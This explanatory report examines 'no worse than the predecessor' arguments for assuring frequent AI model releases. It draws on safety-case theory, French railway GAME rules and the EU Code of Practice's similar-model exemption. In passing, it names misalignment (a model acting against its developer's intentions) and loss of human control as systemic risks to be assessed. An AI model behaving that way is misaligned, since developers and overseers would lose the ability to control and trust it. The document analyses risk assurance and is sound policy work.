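# "No worse than the predecessor" arguments for assuring frequent AI model updates

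## What does a "no worse than the predecessor" argument claim?

A "no worse than the predecessor" argument claims that a new version of a product is acceptable to release because it is at least as safe as the last version, which someone has already accepted. The argument appeals to developers of large AI models, who now release new versions every few weeks and would otherwise have to prove each one safe from scratch. It is a type of comparison argument, also called a delta argument. The system that the new version is compared with is the baseline, and when the baseline is the developer's own previous released model, it is called the predecessor.

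### Safety cases and hazards

A comparison argument normally forms part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its four components are objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that explain why the system meets those objectives, evidence that supports the arguments, and a scope that sets out the conditions under which the case holds. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

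In Buhl and colleagues' illustrative sketch for a large AI model, the objective defines the risk as unacceptable if the model has a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The scope allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for some further training. Once development has used up these allowances, the developer must prepare a new case.

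The safety case method is much older than its use in AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction in the UK nuclear industry to 1965. In such industries, engineers start by identifying hazards, the distinct ways in which a system could cause harm. They assess the risk of each hazard, put controls in place, decide what level of risk they will accept and write all of it down. They then build the safety case's argument from that record. For an AI model, the hazards might include helping a novice to make a pathogen, deleting a company's files during unattended work, or giving dangerous medical advice.

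Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for using the term "safety case" while leaving out much of the method. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing the finished engine is only one step among many. AI safety cases tend to rest on the developer having looked for dangerous behaviour in the finished model before release and found none. A side-by-side test of two finished models provides the same kind of evidence. If reviewers accepted the predecessor partly because of how its developer built it, they cannot tell from equal test scores whether the developer took the same care with the new model.

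### The release calendar

A full safety case takes a lot of work. The evidence in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a report on how the developer identified the risks, consultation with experts on which capabilities would be dangerous, an evaluation report, a report from outside testers who attacked the model, and a forecast of how later enhancements could change what the model can do. Someone outside the developer's own team should then review the case before it goes to whoever decides on the release.

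By comparison, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had eight launches between 9 June and 9 November 2026, or one about every 22 days. It had released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and the eight launches began with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic announced later models in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (30 June), *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (24 July), *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (22 September), *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (7 October), and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November). Its *Release notes* add Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and it launched Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. The gaps within a single product line are longer but still short by the standards of safety engineering. Opus 5.5 came 60 days after Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 came 69 days after Fable 5.1.

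A developer that releases several models a year has an obvious reason to prefer an argument that lets it keep most of the last safety case and add only what has changed. This remains true even though the pace of releases may slow. According to HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară*, which cites CNN, Anthropic has moved the first stages of training its next model from November to January to give its safety work more time.

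### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Besides speed, a "no worse than the predecessor" argument has the advantage of relying on marginal risk rather than absolute risk. A system's absolute risk is the total risk it poses, and its marginal risk is the difference between that total and the risk of a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has good data on how often a given model would cause one, and no practical test could confirm a probability of one in ten million per year. But a developer can give two models the same thousand dangerous requests and count how often each one complies.

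Developers already make both absolute and marginal claims about their updates. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* (Goel) reports that Anthropic believes high-stakes risks from misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) remain low, which is an absolute claim. Anthropic also considers Fable 5.2's safeguards in cybersecurity and biology as robust as those of Fable 5.1, which is a marginal claim.

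A figure for marginal risk means nothing until someone names the baseline. Williams and colleagues list four possibilities for AI:

- human performance on the same task;
- the state of the world at an earlier time, for example when people had only the models of 2023;
- the company's own previous model;
- a competitor's model.

The choice of baseline can change both the size and the sign of the marginal risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a risk of 50 on some scale. Its marginal risk is 1 compared with its predecessor, at 49; −30 compared with a careless rival's model, at 80; and 45 compared with the world before such models, at 5. All three figures are correct, so a developer that chooses its baseline after seeing them can pick the one that makes its model look safest.

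Transport regulators also compare new systems with old ones. The French rule known as GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*), for example, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. Rivals' AI models are hard to use as a baseline because a developer can rarely see what safeguards a rival has in place. The predecessor, which is the baseline this report considers, is the one a developer knows best. The developer has access to both models, can run the same test on both on the same day, and may have records of how the old one behaved in use.

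### The three premises

Written out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. The baseline B was acceptable.
2. The new model N is no worse than B.
3. The use and the standard of acceptance have not changed.

Let R(B) and R(N) be the absolute risks of the two models and T the highest risk that the standard allows. Let d be the largest worsening that still counts as "no worse"; statisticians call it the non-inferiority margin, and a developer should fix it before testing. The first premise becomes R(B) ≤ T and the second becomes R(N) ≤ R(B) + d. Since R(B) is at most T, it follows that

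R(N) ≤ T + d.

The third premise allows the same R and T to appear in the other two, though it has no line of its own in this arithmetic.

If d is zero, the new model meets the standard, but if d is larger than zero, the new model may slightly exceed the limit. With the threshold of one in ten million per year from the sketch above and an allowed worsening of one in a hundred million, the argument guarantees only that the new model's risk is at most 1.1 in ten million, which is 10% over the limit. To guarantee that the new model stays within the limit, the developer has to show that the predecessor passed by a margin of at least d, that is, R(B) ≤ T − d.

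The second premise alone doesn't establish the new model's absolute risk, because it only compares the model with its predecessor. Suppose the predecessor had a one in a thousand chance per year of causing such a disaster, and the new model has the same chance. The new model is then no worse than its predecessor, but its risk is ten thousand times the threshold.

The third premise is easy to overlook because it concerns things outside the model. A system's risk depends on its use and safeguards as well as on the underlying model. For example, Anthropic explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A reviewer's acceptance of Fable therefore does not extend to Mythos.

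Williams and colleagues note that accident risks, such as bad health advice, are likely to grow with the number of users. Anthropic cut the price of Fable from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (the units of text on which it bills) between versions 5.1 and 5.2. If a lower price brings in more users, the total risk can rise even though each conversation is as safe as before. T can also change, for instance when a regulator accepts less risk after an accident.

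### Comparison arguments in a published taxonomy

The most systematic attempt to classify such arguments is *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from Data61, the data research arm of Australia's national science agency CSIRO. It reviews 112 studies and sorts their claims, arguments and evidence. It counts nine studies that explicitly use a comparative argument and five more that do so implicitly.

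They separate absolute safety claims ("System X is acceptably safe" for a given purpose) from marginal ones, such as the claim that X is at least as safe as the previous deployed version on relevant misuse benchmarks. That marginal claim is about benchmark results, whereas R in the inequality above is risk, so a developer needs a further argument to infer risk from the benchmark results.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish two ways to compare a new system with a baseline. The developer can measure both systems and show, for example, that the new one's error rate is no higher than the baseline's at 95% confidence. Alternatively, the developer can argue that the new system is safe because it is similar to one that is safe. Their example of this second approach is a diagnostic tool that has the same architecture and data checks as one hospitals have used safely for two years, and differs only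 in its interface. They warn that such analogies become weaker as the systems become less alike.

Their closest example to an AI update is a language model whose earlier versions have run safely in production for over a year. The new version meets or exceeds the earlier versions' safety benchmarks, so the developer infers that it is safe too. The year of safe use serves as the first premise. Anthropic releases models too often to have a year of use before each update. Opus 5 had been on the market for two months when its successor arrived.

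Two of the paper's reusable patterns rely on comparison. The "marginal-risk pattern" is for cases with no right answer to test against, often because nobody rigorously validated the existing system. The developer chooses and justifies a comparator, and matches the tasks, data and conditions. The developer then compares the two systems on three kinds of measures: how stable their answers are when a question changes slightly, how well they perform on controlled safety-relevant tasks, and how they hold up when people or other AI systems probe them for failures. Finally, the developer combines the results to show, at a stated level of confidence, that any worsening is no larger than a given margin.

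Lee and colleagues try this pattern on an AI system that replaces one of two human reviewers of government tenders. On 200 synthetic cases, the average inconsistency was 3.0% for pairs of humans and 2.8% for pairs of one human and the AI system. The marginal risk is therefore −0.2 percentage points, and the comparison succeeds. For the next step they set a limit of 5%, but they compare it with the 2.8% itself instead of the difference. This checks absolute risk against a ceiling, although they use the notation for marginal risk and don't remark on the change. If 5 percentage points were the margin for the difference, a process with an inconsistency of 8% would count as no worse than one with 3%.

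The "continuous-evolution pattern" fits successive releases better. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after an update. This is an absolute claim, and the word "remains" presupposes the first premise. Four things support the claim: the developer followed a formal procedure for changes and can reverse them; the new version shows no statistically significant degradation on safety benchmarks against the old one; running safety indicators stay within limits that the developer declared in advance; and an audit trail records who approved the update. Only the benchmark result compares one version with another, and it is weaker evidence than it sounds because a small test can easily miss a real decline. The running indicators can catch some of the declines that the benchmarks miss, though mostly after release.

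Lee and colleagues found that, in the studies they reviewed, authors who claim "no worse than" a baseline often don't explain how the baseline's own safety was assured, or don't give a numerical threshold. In the terms used above, they often assert the second premise without establishing the first or fixing d. Anyone assessing such an argument needs to know whether anyone showed that the predecessor was safe and by what margin, whether tests can reveal that a new model is worse on each hazard, and how much of the old evidence still applies once the model can do more and people use it differently. If every release may be worse by d, they also need to know how far the tenth release is from T.

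## How does railway law compare a new system with an existing one?

French safety law for metros and tramways includes a version of the "no worse" argument, with conditions relevant to each of its premises. Article 3 of decree 2017-440 of 30 March 2017 sets out the GAME principle for guided public transport. Anyone who designs, builds or modifies such a system must make it at least as safe overall, for passengers, staff and third parties, as a baseline. The baseline can be the existing level of safety, adjusted for progress in the "rules of the art" (the standards, technical guides and official recommendations shared by engineers in the field). It can also be the level of safety that comparable systems achieve, based on operating experience.

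The decree doesn't explain how to prove equivalence, so applicants use *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport. The guide isn't binding, but applicants who follow it are presumed to comply. Applicants may use another method if an independent assessor evaluates it and the state's inspectors formally accept it. The GAME principle applies to every new system and every modification, including minor ones.

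In its guide, STRMTG limits what an applicant may count towards equivalence. A new tram line may save lives because some of its passengers used to drive, but the applicant may not include those lives in the comparison. Otherwise a tram much less safe than other trams could pass by being safer than a car, and standards would fall over time. STRMTG also forbids applicants to offset a higher risk of mass accidents with a lower risk of individual ones.

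### Three means of demonstration

Where a binding technical regulation covers the system, the applicant must follow it. Beyond that, STRMTG accepts three means of demonstration, which an applicant can combine:

- **Recognised rules.** The applicant shows that the system conforms to the relevant rules of the art in force when the authorities settle the plan for the demonstration. These rules set the lowest level of safety that needs no further justification.
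- **Comparison with an existing system.** The applicant lists the differences between the new system and a reference system, and deals with each of them. This is open to an applicant when no applicable and relevant rules exist.
- **Explicit risk analysis.** The applicant analyses each potential accident, using the railway standard EN 50126-1 or another recognised method, and shows that the system meets a safety objective fixed in advance. This is necessary when neither of the other means applies, as with an innovation that has no reference system. An applicant can also choose it over a comparison.

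Comparison therefore comes second, after conformity to a standard. This order makes sense because a standard usually draws on experience with many systems, while a single reference system may owe its good record to luck or easy local conditions.

A risk analysis can be quantitative or qualitative. STRMTG considers a purely quantitative demonstration unsuitable for a whole transport system because too many factors interact, though one may be the best choice for a single function.

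Proving that each part is safe doesn't prove that the whole system is safe, whichever means the applicant uses. Every metro or tramway has its own combination of track, vehicles, signals, operating rules and surroundings. A reliable braking system and a reliable signalling system can still fail together if one sends the other a message in the wrong format. The applicant must therefore identify the risks of the whole system, derive safety requirements for every part and every interface between parts, and trace those requirements through development into operation and maintenance.

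### Conditions for a comparison

A new line often consists largely of equipment that already runs elsewhere. STRMTG recognises that designers legitimately want to avoid repeating existing demonstrations, and it allows them to reuse the earlier work under several conditions.

The reference system must have run for at least two years with favourable experience, meaning no accident or near-accident has revealed a safety defect. A near-accident is an event that could have killed or injured someone in other circumstances. Including near-accidents makes the condition considerably stricter, because they are more common than accidents and can reveal a defect before anyone gets hurt.

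Two years without an accident is weak evidence about rare accidents, because the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 a year at 95% confidence (by a standard statistical rule, three divided by the number of years observed). The two-year requirement works better as a check on earlier safety analysis than as a replacement for it. Where the reference system has a complete safety file, the applicant can take the required level of safety from the analyses in that file. An AI model replaced after two months would fall 22 months short of the two-year requirement.

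The applicant must name the reference system early, when the authorities decide how the demonstration will work. This makes it harder to test the new system first and then look for an existing one that it matches. Among systems with the required two years in service, STRMTG prefers one that entered service recently.

The reference system must also have comparable functions and operating conditions, and a relevant safety objective. An applicant should compare a metro with a metro and a tramway with a tramway, although exceptions are possible for some functions common to both. STRMTG doubts that a comparable system always exists for the way a tramway fits into a street, because the risk depends on local traffic, speeds and road users. Experience at one junction can inform the design of another, but the applicant must still take account of regulations or accepted professional practice.

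An applicant may use different reference systems for different parts, for example one for the brakes and another for the doors. STRMTG advises using few reference systems and paying particular attention to the interfaces between parts. The interfaces need this attention because parts that have each run safely for years may never have run together.

The applicant must know the reference system thoroughly, including its exact configuration, its limits, the operating conditions it needs and any requirements that its designers passed on to the people who run and maintain it. Without this knowledge, the applicant can't reliably list the differences between the two systems. If a door works safely only because staff adjust it every month, someone who compares only the designs will miss that.

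STRMTG then requires the applicant to justify the claim that the list of differences is exhaustive. This is probably the hardest condition to meet, because engineers can test or analyse each listed difference, but those tests cannot show that the list is complete. The applicant has to argue for completeness from how the engineers searched, for example by comparing the two systems part by part and then comparing their operating and maintenance rules.

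Even if the list of differences is complete, the safety file must also describe the new system in full and include safety evidence for the reference system and, where necessary, for the new one. A reviewer who saw only the differences couldn't tell if one was missing, or if two individually harmless changes were dangerous together.

The location of the reference system also matters. STRMTG accepts a French system if it meets the rules' conditions on experience and progress. If no French system qualifies, the applicant can use one from another EU country, or from a country that applies equivalent rules under an agreement with the EU. A foreign system is acceptable if it meets the same conditions and an independent, accredited or state-approved body has evaluated it against standards that the French authorities recognise. Otherwise, the authorities decide case by case. A good operating record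 doesn't by itself make up for a missing evaluation.

### Progress in the rules and unsatisfactory references

A system can have a clean record and still fall short of current standards, so the applicant must identify every gap between the rules that applied to the reference system and those in force now, and close or justify each one.

In the notation of the previous section, this condition deals with a change in T, the highest risk that the standard allows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that T was 10 when the authorities approved the reference system, whose risk R(B) is 8, and that better practice has since lowered T to 6. A new system with a risk of 8 is as safe as the reference system but exceeds today's limit. The reference system may still be in use, but that doesn't justify building another one like it.

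STRMTG applies the same reasoning to a reference system whose safety is unsatisfactory. Showing that a new system is equivalent to it can't justify putting the new one into service. The guide adds that conforming to a system already in operation isn't necessarily enough for authorisation.

The allowance for progress means that the required level of safety tends to rise from one generation of systems to the next. However, an applicant can ask the authorities to accept a justified gap, and the allowance has little effect in a field where nobody updates the standards to include better practice.

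### The European method

GAME takes a slightly different form on France's national railway network, where the baseline is the network itself immediately before a change. An order of 19 March 2012 requires any change to leave the network's overall safety at least equivalent to its previous level. EPSF, France's railway safety authority, explains this in its *Guide à l’usage des demandeurs d’autorisation de mise en service d’installations fixes* (2020), for applicants who want to bring fixed installations such as track and signalling into service. EPSF suggests estimating the previous level from operating experience and from statistics on indicators related to the change.

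Applicants on this network also follow the common safety method in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). It applies to technical and operational changes, and to organisational changes that could affect operation or maintenance. A tram-train, which combines features of an urban tramway and a main-line railway, falls under both the French decree for guided transport and the national rules for the railway system.

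The method starts by asking whether a change is significant. The proposer, who is usually the railway company, infrastructure manager or manufacturer behind the change, first considers whether it affects safety at all. If it does, the proposer judges its significance from these criteria:

- the worst credible consequence of a failure;
- how novel the change is, for the sector and for the organisation making it;
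- how complex it is;
- whether the proposer can monitor it and intervene throughout its life;
- whether the proposer can return to the old system;
- whether earlier small changes make it significant when taken together.

If the change isn't significant, the proposer records why and doesn't need to carry out a full risk assessment under the regulation. If it is significant, the proposer defines the system, identifies its hazards and the safety measures they require, shows that the system meets those requirements, and manages the hazards from then on. An independent body assesses the process and its results. EPSF notes that the proposer must keep the record of hazards up to date throughout the system's life, including after authorisation.

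The regulation has three principles for deciding whether a risk is acceptable: application of codes of practice, comparison with a reference system, and explicit risk estimation. They closely resemble STRMTG's three means but have no order of priority, so a proposer on the main line can start with a comparison even when a standard is available.

EPSF describes GAME as a goal for the railway system as a whole, whereas the European method of comparison with a reference system is one way to judge particular risks. A proposer can reach the goal by combining all three principles. For example, in a new signalling installation, a proposer might apply an established code to electrical safety, compare the track sensors with a reference system, and explicitly estimate the risks of the new software.

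The European Commission defines a reference system as "a system proven in use to have an acceptable safety level" that can serve as a standard of comparison. The definition therefore includes the first premise of the comparison argument, that the baseline was acceptable. It also requires proof from use, so a prototype with excellent test results wouldn't qualify. Unlike the French guide, the definition sets no minimum period of operation.

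The regulation applies its acceptance principles to specific hazards, so a difference between the two systems need not invalidate the whole comparison. For the hazards that the difference affects, however, similarity is no longer enough to show that the risk is acceptable. The proposer needs a further argument, based on another suitable reference system, a code of practice or an explicit risk estimate. If none of these supports the new design as it stands, the proposer has to add safety measures or change the design.

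Explicit estimation can support claims of lower risk than operating experience can. As amended in 2015, the regulation defines a "highly improbable" failure as one that occurs at most once in a billion operating hours. If a metro line runs 20 trains for 18 hours a day each, two years without a given failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that it occurs less than about once in 88,000 train-hours. That upper limit is more than 10,000 times the highly improbable rate. To support the stricter figure, engineers have to analyse how the components can fail and how the design contains those failures.

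EN 50126, the European standard on railway reliability and safety, also includes GAME, which it has called by the older name GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"). The standard describes two alternative criteria that don't need an existing system as a baseline. MEM, or minimum endogenous mortality, limits the risk from a new technical system to a small fraction of the death rate in the age group least likely to die. ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

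### An example: door obstacle detection on a metro

Metro doors must detect a bag strap, a coat or a hand caught between them. STRMTG's template for recording a demonstration uses this obstacle detection as its sample entry. The entry gives conformity with the rules of the art as the means of demonstration and names EN 14752, the railway standard for door systems. Because there are no differences to list, the entry then records a favourable assessment. An operator whose new detector falls wholly within that standard can do the same without comparing it with an existing one.

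A comparison is useful when the standard doesn't cover part of the new detector. Suppose that lines A and B are both in France, and that the doors on line A, a driverless metro, detect obstacles by sensing resistance as they close. The operator wants to replace this with a camera and software that recognises objects in the gap, but no standard covers the software. Line B has used the same camera and software for three years. Both lines are invented, but the steps follow STRMTG's guide.

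The operator first checks whether the modification is substantial. A modification is substantial if it changes the demonstration in the line's safety file. Line A's file relies on the resistance sensor, so this modification is substantial, and the operator must submit a revised demonstration for independent evaluation and official approval.

Next, the operator checks that line B qualifies as a reference system. Three years of service is long enough, but the operator also needs line B's incident records. A near-accident would have exposed a defect and ruled out line B, for example if a train had left a station with a passenger's strap caught in the door, even if the passenger had pulled free unhurt. Suppose the records show no such incident. The operator then names line B as the reference in the preliminary safety file.

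The engineers go through the equipment, the operating conditions and the maintenance rules, and find five differences.

| How line A differs from line B | Why it matters | What the operator does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line A has no drivers, while drivers on line B look along the train before leaving | Nobody on line A would see an object that the camera missed | Analyses the risk explicitly and keeps the resistance sensor as a second check | Closed |
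| Two of line A's platforms are curved | The camera sees less of the door edge | Adds a camera at each platform and tests detection there | Closed |
| Staff on line A clean the lenses weekly instead of nightly | Dirt could hide a thin strap | Changes the schedule to nightly cleaning | Closed |
| The door standard has changed since line B opened | Line B met older requirements | Applies the current edition to the parts it covers | Closed |
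| Line A is more crowded at rush hour | Frequent false alarms could lead control-room staff to override the detector | Has not yet found a solution | Open |

The first difference weakens the whole reference, because Line B's clean record comes from a camera and a driver working together. The camera may have missed a strap once a month, and the driver may have noticed it every time. The operator can't tell from the record how well the camera would work alone, so it has to assess this hazard by explicit risk analysis. Keeping the old sensor gives the new system a second chance to detect an obstacle, but the operator must check that the camera and the sensor don't tend to miss the same objects.

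While the last entry is open, the operator has not shown equivalence. Suppose it then introduces a rule that control-room staff may override the detector only after someone has inspected the door. Once tests show that trains can still run on time and that staff follow the rule, the operator closes the entry. It sends the independent assessor a full description of the door system, the safety evidence from line B, the list of differences with the reasons for believing it complete, and the results for each entry. If the assessor and the authorities accept this file, the operator can make the change.

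A difference that nobody listed could still invalidate the comparison. For example, the lights on line A might flicker in a way that confuses the camera. If the engineers never compared the lighting, they could close every entry in the table and still reach the wrong conclusion. The search for differences therefore needs as much scrutiny as the tests that follow it.

### Automated road transport

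Article R. 3152-2 of France's transport code extends GAME from railways to automated road transport systems, such as driverless shuttles that run on a predefined route or in a predefined area. The article repeats the principle in the 2017 decree and adds that the comparison must take account of reasonably foreseeable traffic on the route. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) explains how to apply the article. The first version of the guide dates from December 2021, and the second, of 13 November 2025, added systems that carry goods.

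The road guide keeps the same three approaches and again gives priority to regulations and recognised technical standards. It still requires two years' operation with good experience, but no longer requires the reference system to be in service. An automated road system normally needs another automated road system as its reference, so a human-driven bus with a long safety record can't be the reference for the whole system. However, an approved assessor may accept a different kind of transport as the reference for a shared component.

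Two of the rules are more explicit than in the metro guide. STRMTG requires the applicant to show, for every difference, that the new system is no less safe than the reference. Even when a modification affects only one component, the applicant must show this for the entire transport system, including the vehicles, the route and the rules for operating and maintaining them. The allowance for progress in the rules of the art is narrower, because it applies only to the part that changes.

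A modification that leaves the safety evaluation unchanged requires less work, because the analysis that establishes this also demonstrates compliance with GAME. If an operator wrongly classes a software update as having no effect on the safety evaluation, it will skip the work that might have revealed the error.

Every route needs its own safety analysis, whatever approach the applicant uses for the vehicle. A shuttle that has run for two years without incident on a quiet campus may meet cyclists, roadworks and blind corners in a city centre. The analysis has to show that the vehicle can handle the situations on the new route, and it may lead the operator to change the road, the traffic conditions or the vehicle.

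Driverless road transport is new enough that an applicant may find no suitable reference system at all. Article R. 3152-2 provides for this case. Once the applicant has established that no comparable system exists, a specific safety study in line with the rules of the art can determine the level of safety. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) explains how to carry out the study. (The English summary, STRMTG's *Technical Guide for “GAME” demonstration for ARTS*, renders GAME as the "globally at least equivalent principle".)

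The study begins with the system's functions, the safe states it can reach and the ways it can keep working after a partial failure. Engineers then work back from possible accidents to their causes, and forward from possible malfunctions to their consequences. Each analysis must include the risks found in the other. For example, engineers might trace a passenger's fall from a train back to a faulty door lock, then work forward from the lock and find that it can also trap people during a fire.

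For each hazard, the engineers look for a recognised standard from another field. They must show that the standard fully covers the hazard in the new setting and doesn't conflict with the standards they have chosen for other hazards. For a powered door that closes with too much force, for example, STRMTG suggests that UN Regulation 107, which covers buses, could be enough. For a door that opens while the vehicle is moving, it proposes either the bus rules with an added analysis of possible failures or the railway door standard, and it expects an explicit analysis.

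An explicit analysis can be qualitative where data are scarce. Where accident data are reliable and representative, the applicant can set a numerical target in accidents per kilometre or per hour of operation, with separate figures for fatal and non-fatal accidents. For collisions, the applicant can start from French police records of injury accidents. The target must reflect competent and careful driving rather than average driving, and STRMTG holds the system to the higher standard of a professional driver. STRMTG also requires cautious assumptions and safety margins, because the technology is new and the public expects a great deal of it.

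Suppose, again with invented figures, that the records imply 4 fatal collisions per billion kilometres for careful professional drivers, and that a safety margin halves this to 2. A fleet that covers 5 million kilometres a year then has an allowance of 0.01 fatal collisions a year, or one in a century. The engineers divide the allowance among the situations that could lead to a collision, and then among functions such as braking and detecting pedestrians. They split each function's share between equipment that breaks down and equipment that works as designed but can't cope with the situation, such as a sensor that fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume.

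## What does the EU Code of Practice allow for similar AI models?

EU rules for advanced AI models also let a company compare a new product with an existing one, though on different terms from railway law. The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" for the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must assess and reduce these risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do this. Under its Appendix 2, a provider that shows a new model to be "similarly safe or safer" than an older one can skip part of the usual scrutiny.

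### Legal status and signatories

The Code dates from 10 July 2025 and is voluntary. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, however. The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

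A provider that doesn't follow the Code must show compliance in some other way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a provider may also receive more requests for information, including about changes to its models after release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2025 as the date the obligations began to apply and 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the Commission.

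### The full assessment

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether it is acceptable, and adds safeguards where it isn't. Every signatory must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of the public or of powerful decision-makers.

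The provider's staff and independent evaluators both test the model. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for testing most risks with most methods. This is about four weeks, which is longer than the average gap between Anthropic's recent launches. A provider can test several models at once, but it still has a strong reason to want an exemption.

The provider reports the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

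### What counts as a safe reference model?

The baseline for a comparison under Appendix 2 is a "safe reference model". A model must meet three conditions to qualify:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the full assessment. In the second case, the provider must have found its systemic risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report.
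2. The signatory has "sufficient visibility" into the model's characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and affordances (the tools, access and other opportunities to act that it has in use).
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

These conditions correspond to the first premise of the comparison argument, that the baseline was acceptable. For a model released after July 2025, the provider needs an assessment to support that premise. For an older model, the release date is enough unless there is reason to doubt the premise.

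The Future of Life Institute's web copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement that the experts who led the drafting made on the day the chapter was published. They name OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market. All three could therefore serve as references without an assessment under the Code. This is unlikely to help the provider of a new flagship model, which will normally be more capable than anything from mid-2025, but it could help a provider that wants to release a small, cheap model with the abilities of o3.

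Samwald and colleagues assume that a signatory has sufficient visibility into every model it developed itself. They assume the same for any other model if the signatory has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters (the numbers, set in training, that determine the model's behaviour). In practice, this condition excludes most rivals' closed models. The assumption about a signatory's own models is generous, because a signatory can have all of a model's parameters and training records and still not know how the model will behave in an unusual situation.

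### What counts as a similarly safe or safer model?

The provider then compares the new model with the reference, one systemic risk at a time. To qualify for a given risk, the new model must meet three further conditions:

1. After identifying the risks, the provider doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. On relevant, light-weight benchmarks that are at least state of the art, all of the new model's scores are lower than or equal to those of the reference, "within a negligible margin of error". The provider may disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in the risk.
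3. The provider knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances, safeguards or other characteristics that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

Under the benchmark condition, a higher score counts against a new model because the benchmarks measure dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or troubleshooting work with viruses. The condition would not suit a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests, where a higher score is safer. A provider would have to consider a fall in refusals under the condition on known differences.

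The Code of Practice doesn't put a number on "negligible", "minor" or "material", so in effect each provider chooses the non-inferiority margin d. The Code does require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainties such as measurement error, so nearly equal scores on a small test may not be enough.

A provider that looks less closely will know of fewer differences, which makes the condition on known differences easier to meet. The Code limits this problem by requiring the provider to identify risks before making the comparison. Its general testing rules also call for open-ended exploration of a model, in addition to fixed benchmarks, to find unexpected behaviour.

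#### When a reference loses its status

A reference model can lose its status, for example if an incident shows that its risks were never acceptable. The provider then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete all the parts of the assessment it skipped. If a provider launches models every few weeks, several later models could depend on the same reference by the time it loses its status.

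Other duties may require the provider to act sooner. A serious incident or near miss involving the reference model can undermine the case for models similar to it, and the provider must then update the Model Reports for those models within a reasonable time. If the provider finds a model's own risks unacceptable, it must restrict or withdraw that model as necessary.

Samwald and colleagues don't directly address whether a similarly safe model can serve as the reference for the next model. A reference released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. The six-month rule describes the relief as an exemption from, or reduction of, parts of that assessment, which suggests that a model given this relief hasn't completed the full assessment and can't be a reference. A provider could reply that its model completed everything the Code required of it. On that reading, the provider could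 compare each release with the last and never return to a fully assessed model.

### What does a qualifying model avoid?

The Code names four exemptions:

- The provider doesn't have to arrange tests by independent external evaluators for a risk where the model qualifies.
- After release, it doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to study that risk. This access would normally cover the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards.
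- It doesn't have to send the AI Office a new Model Report every six months, a duty that otherwise applies to its most capable models. For this exemption, the model must qualify for every identified systemic risk.
- It doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If all of its models qualify, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its general safety framework either.

Three of the four exemptions reduce what outsiders can learn or check. The exemption from external tests may save a fast-moving developer the most time, because a model that qualifies needs neither the tests nor the search for an evaluator. Without the exemption, providers who can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, but only after an early search. Samwald and colleagues suggest a public call of 20 business days for this search.

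The provider keeps most of its other duties. It must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks, decide whether each risk is acceptable, and maintain suitable safeguards and security. After release, it must monitor the model and report serious incidents. It must also give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies every condition for the reference model and the new model, and explains why no external evaluator was involved.

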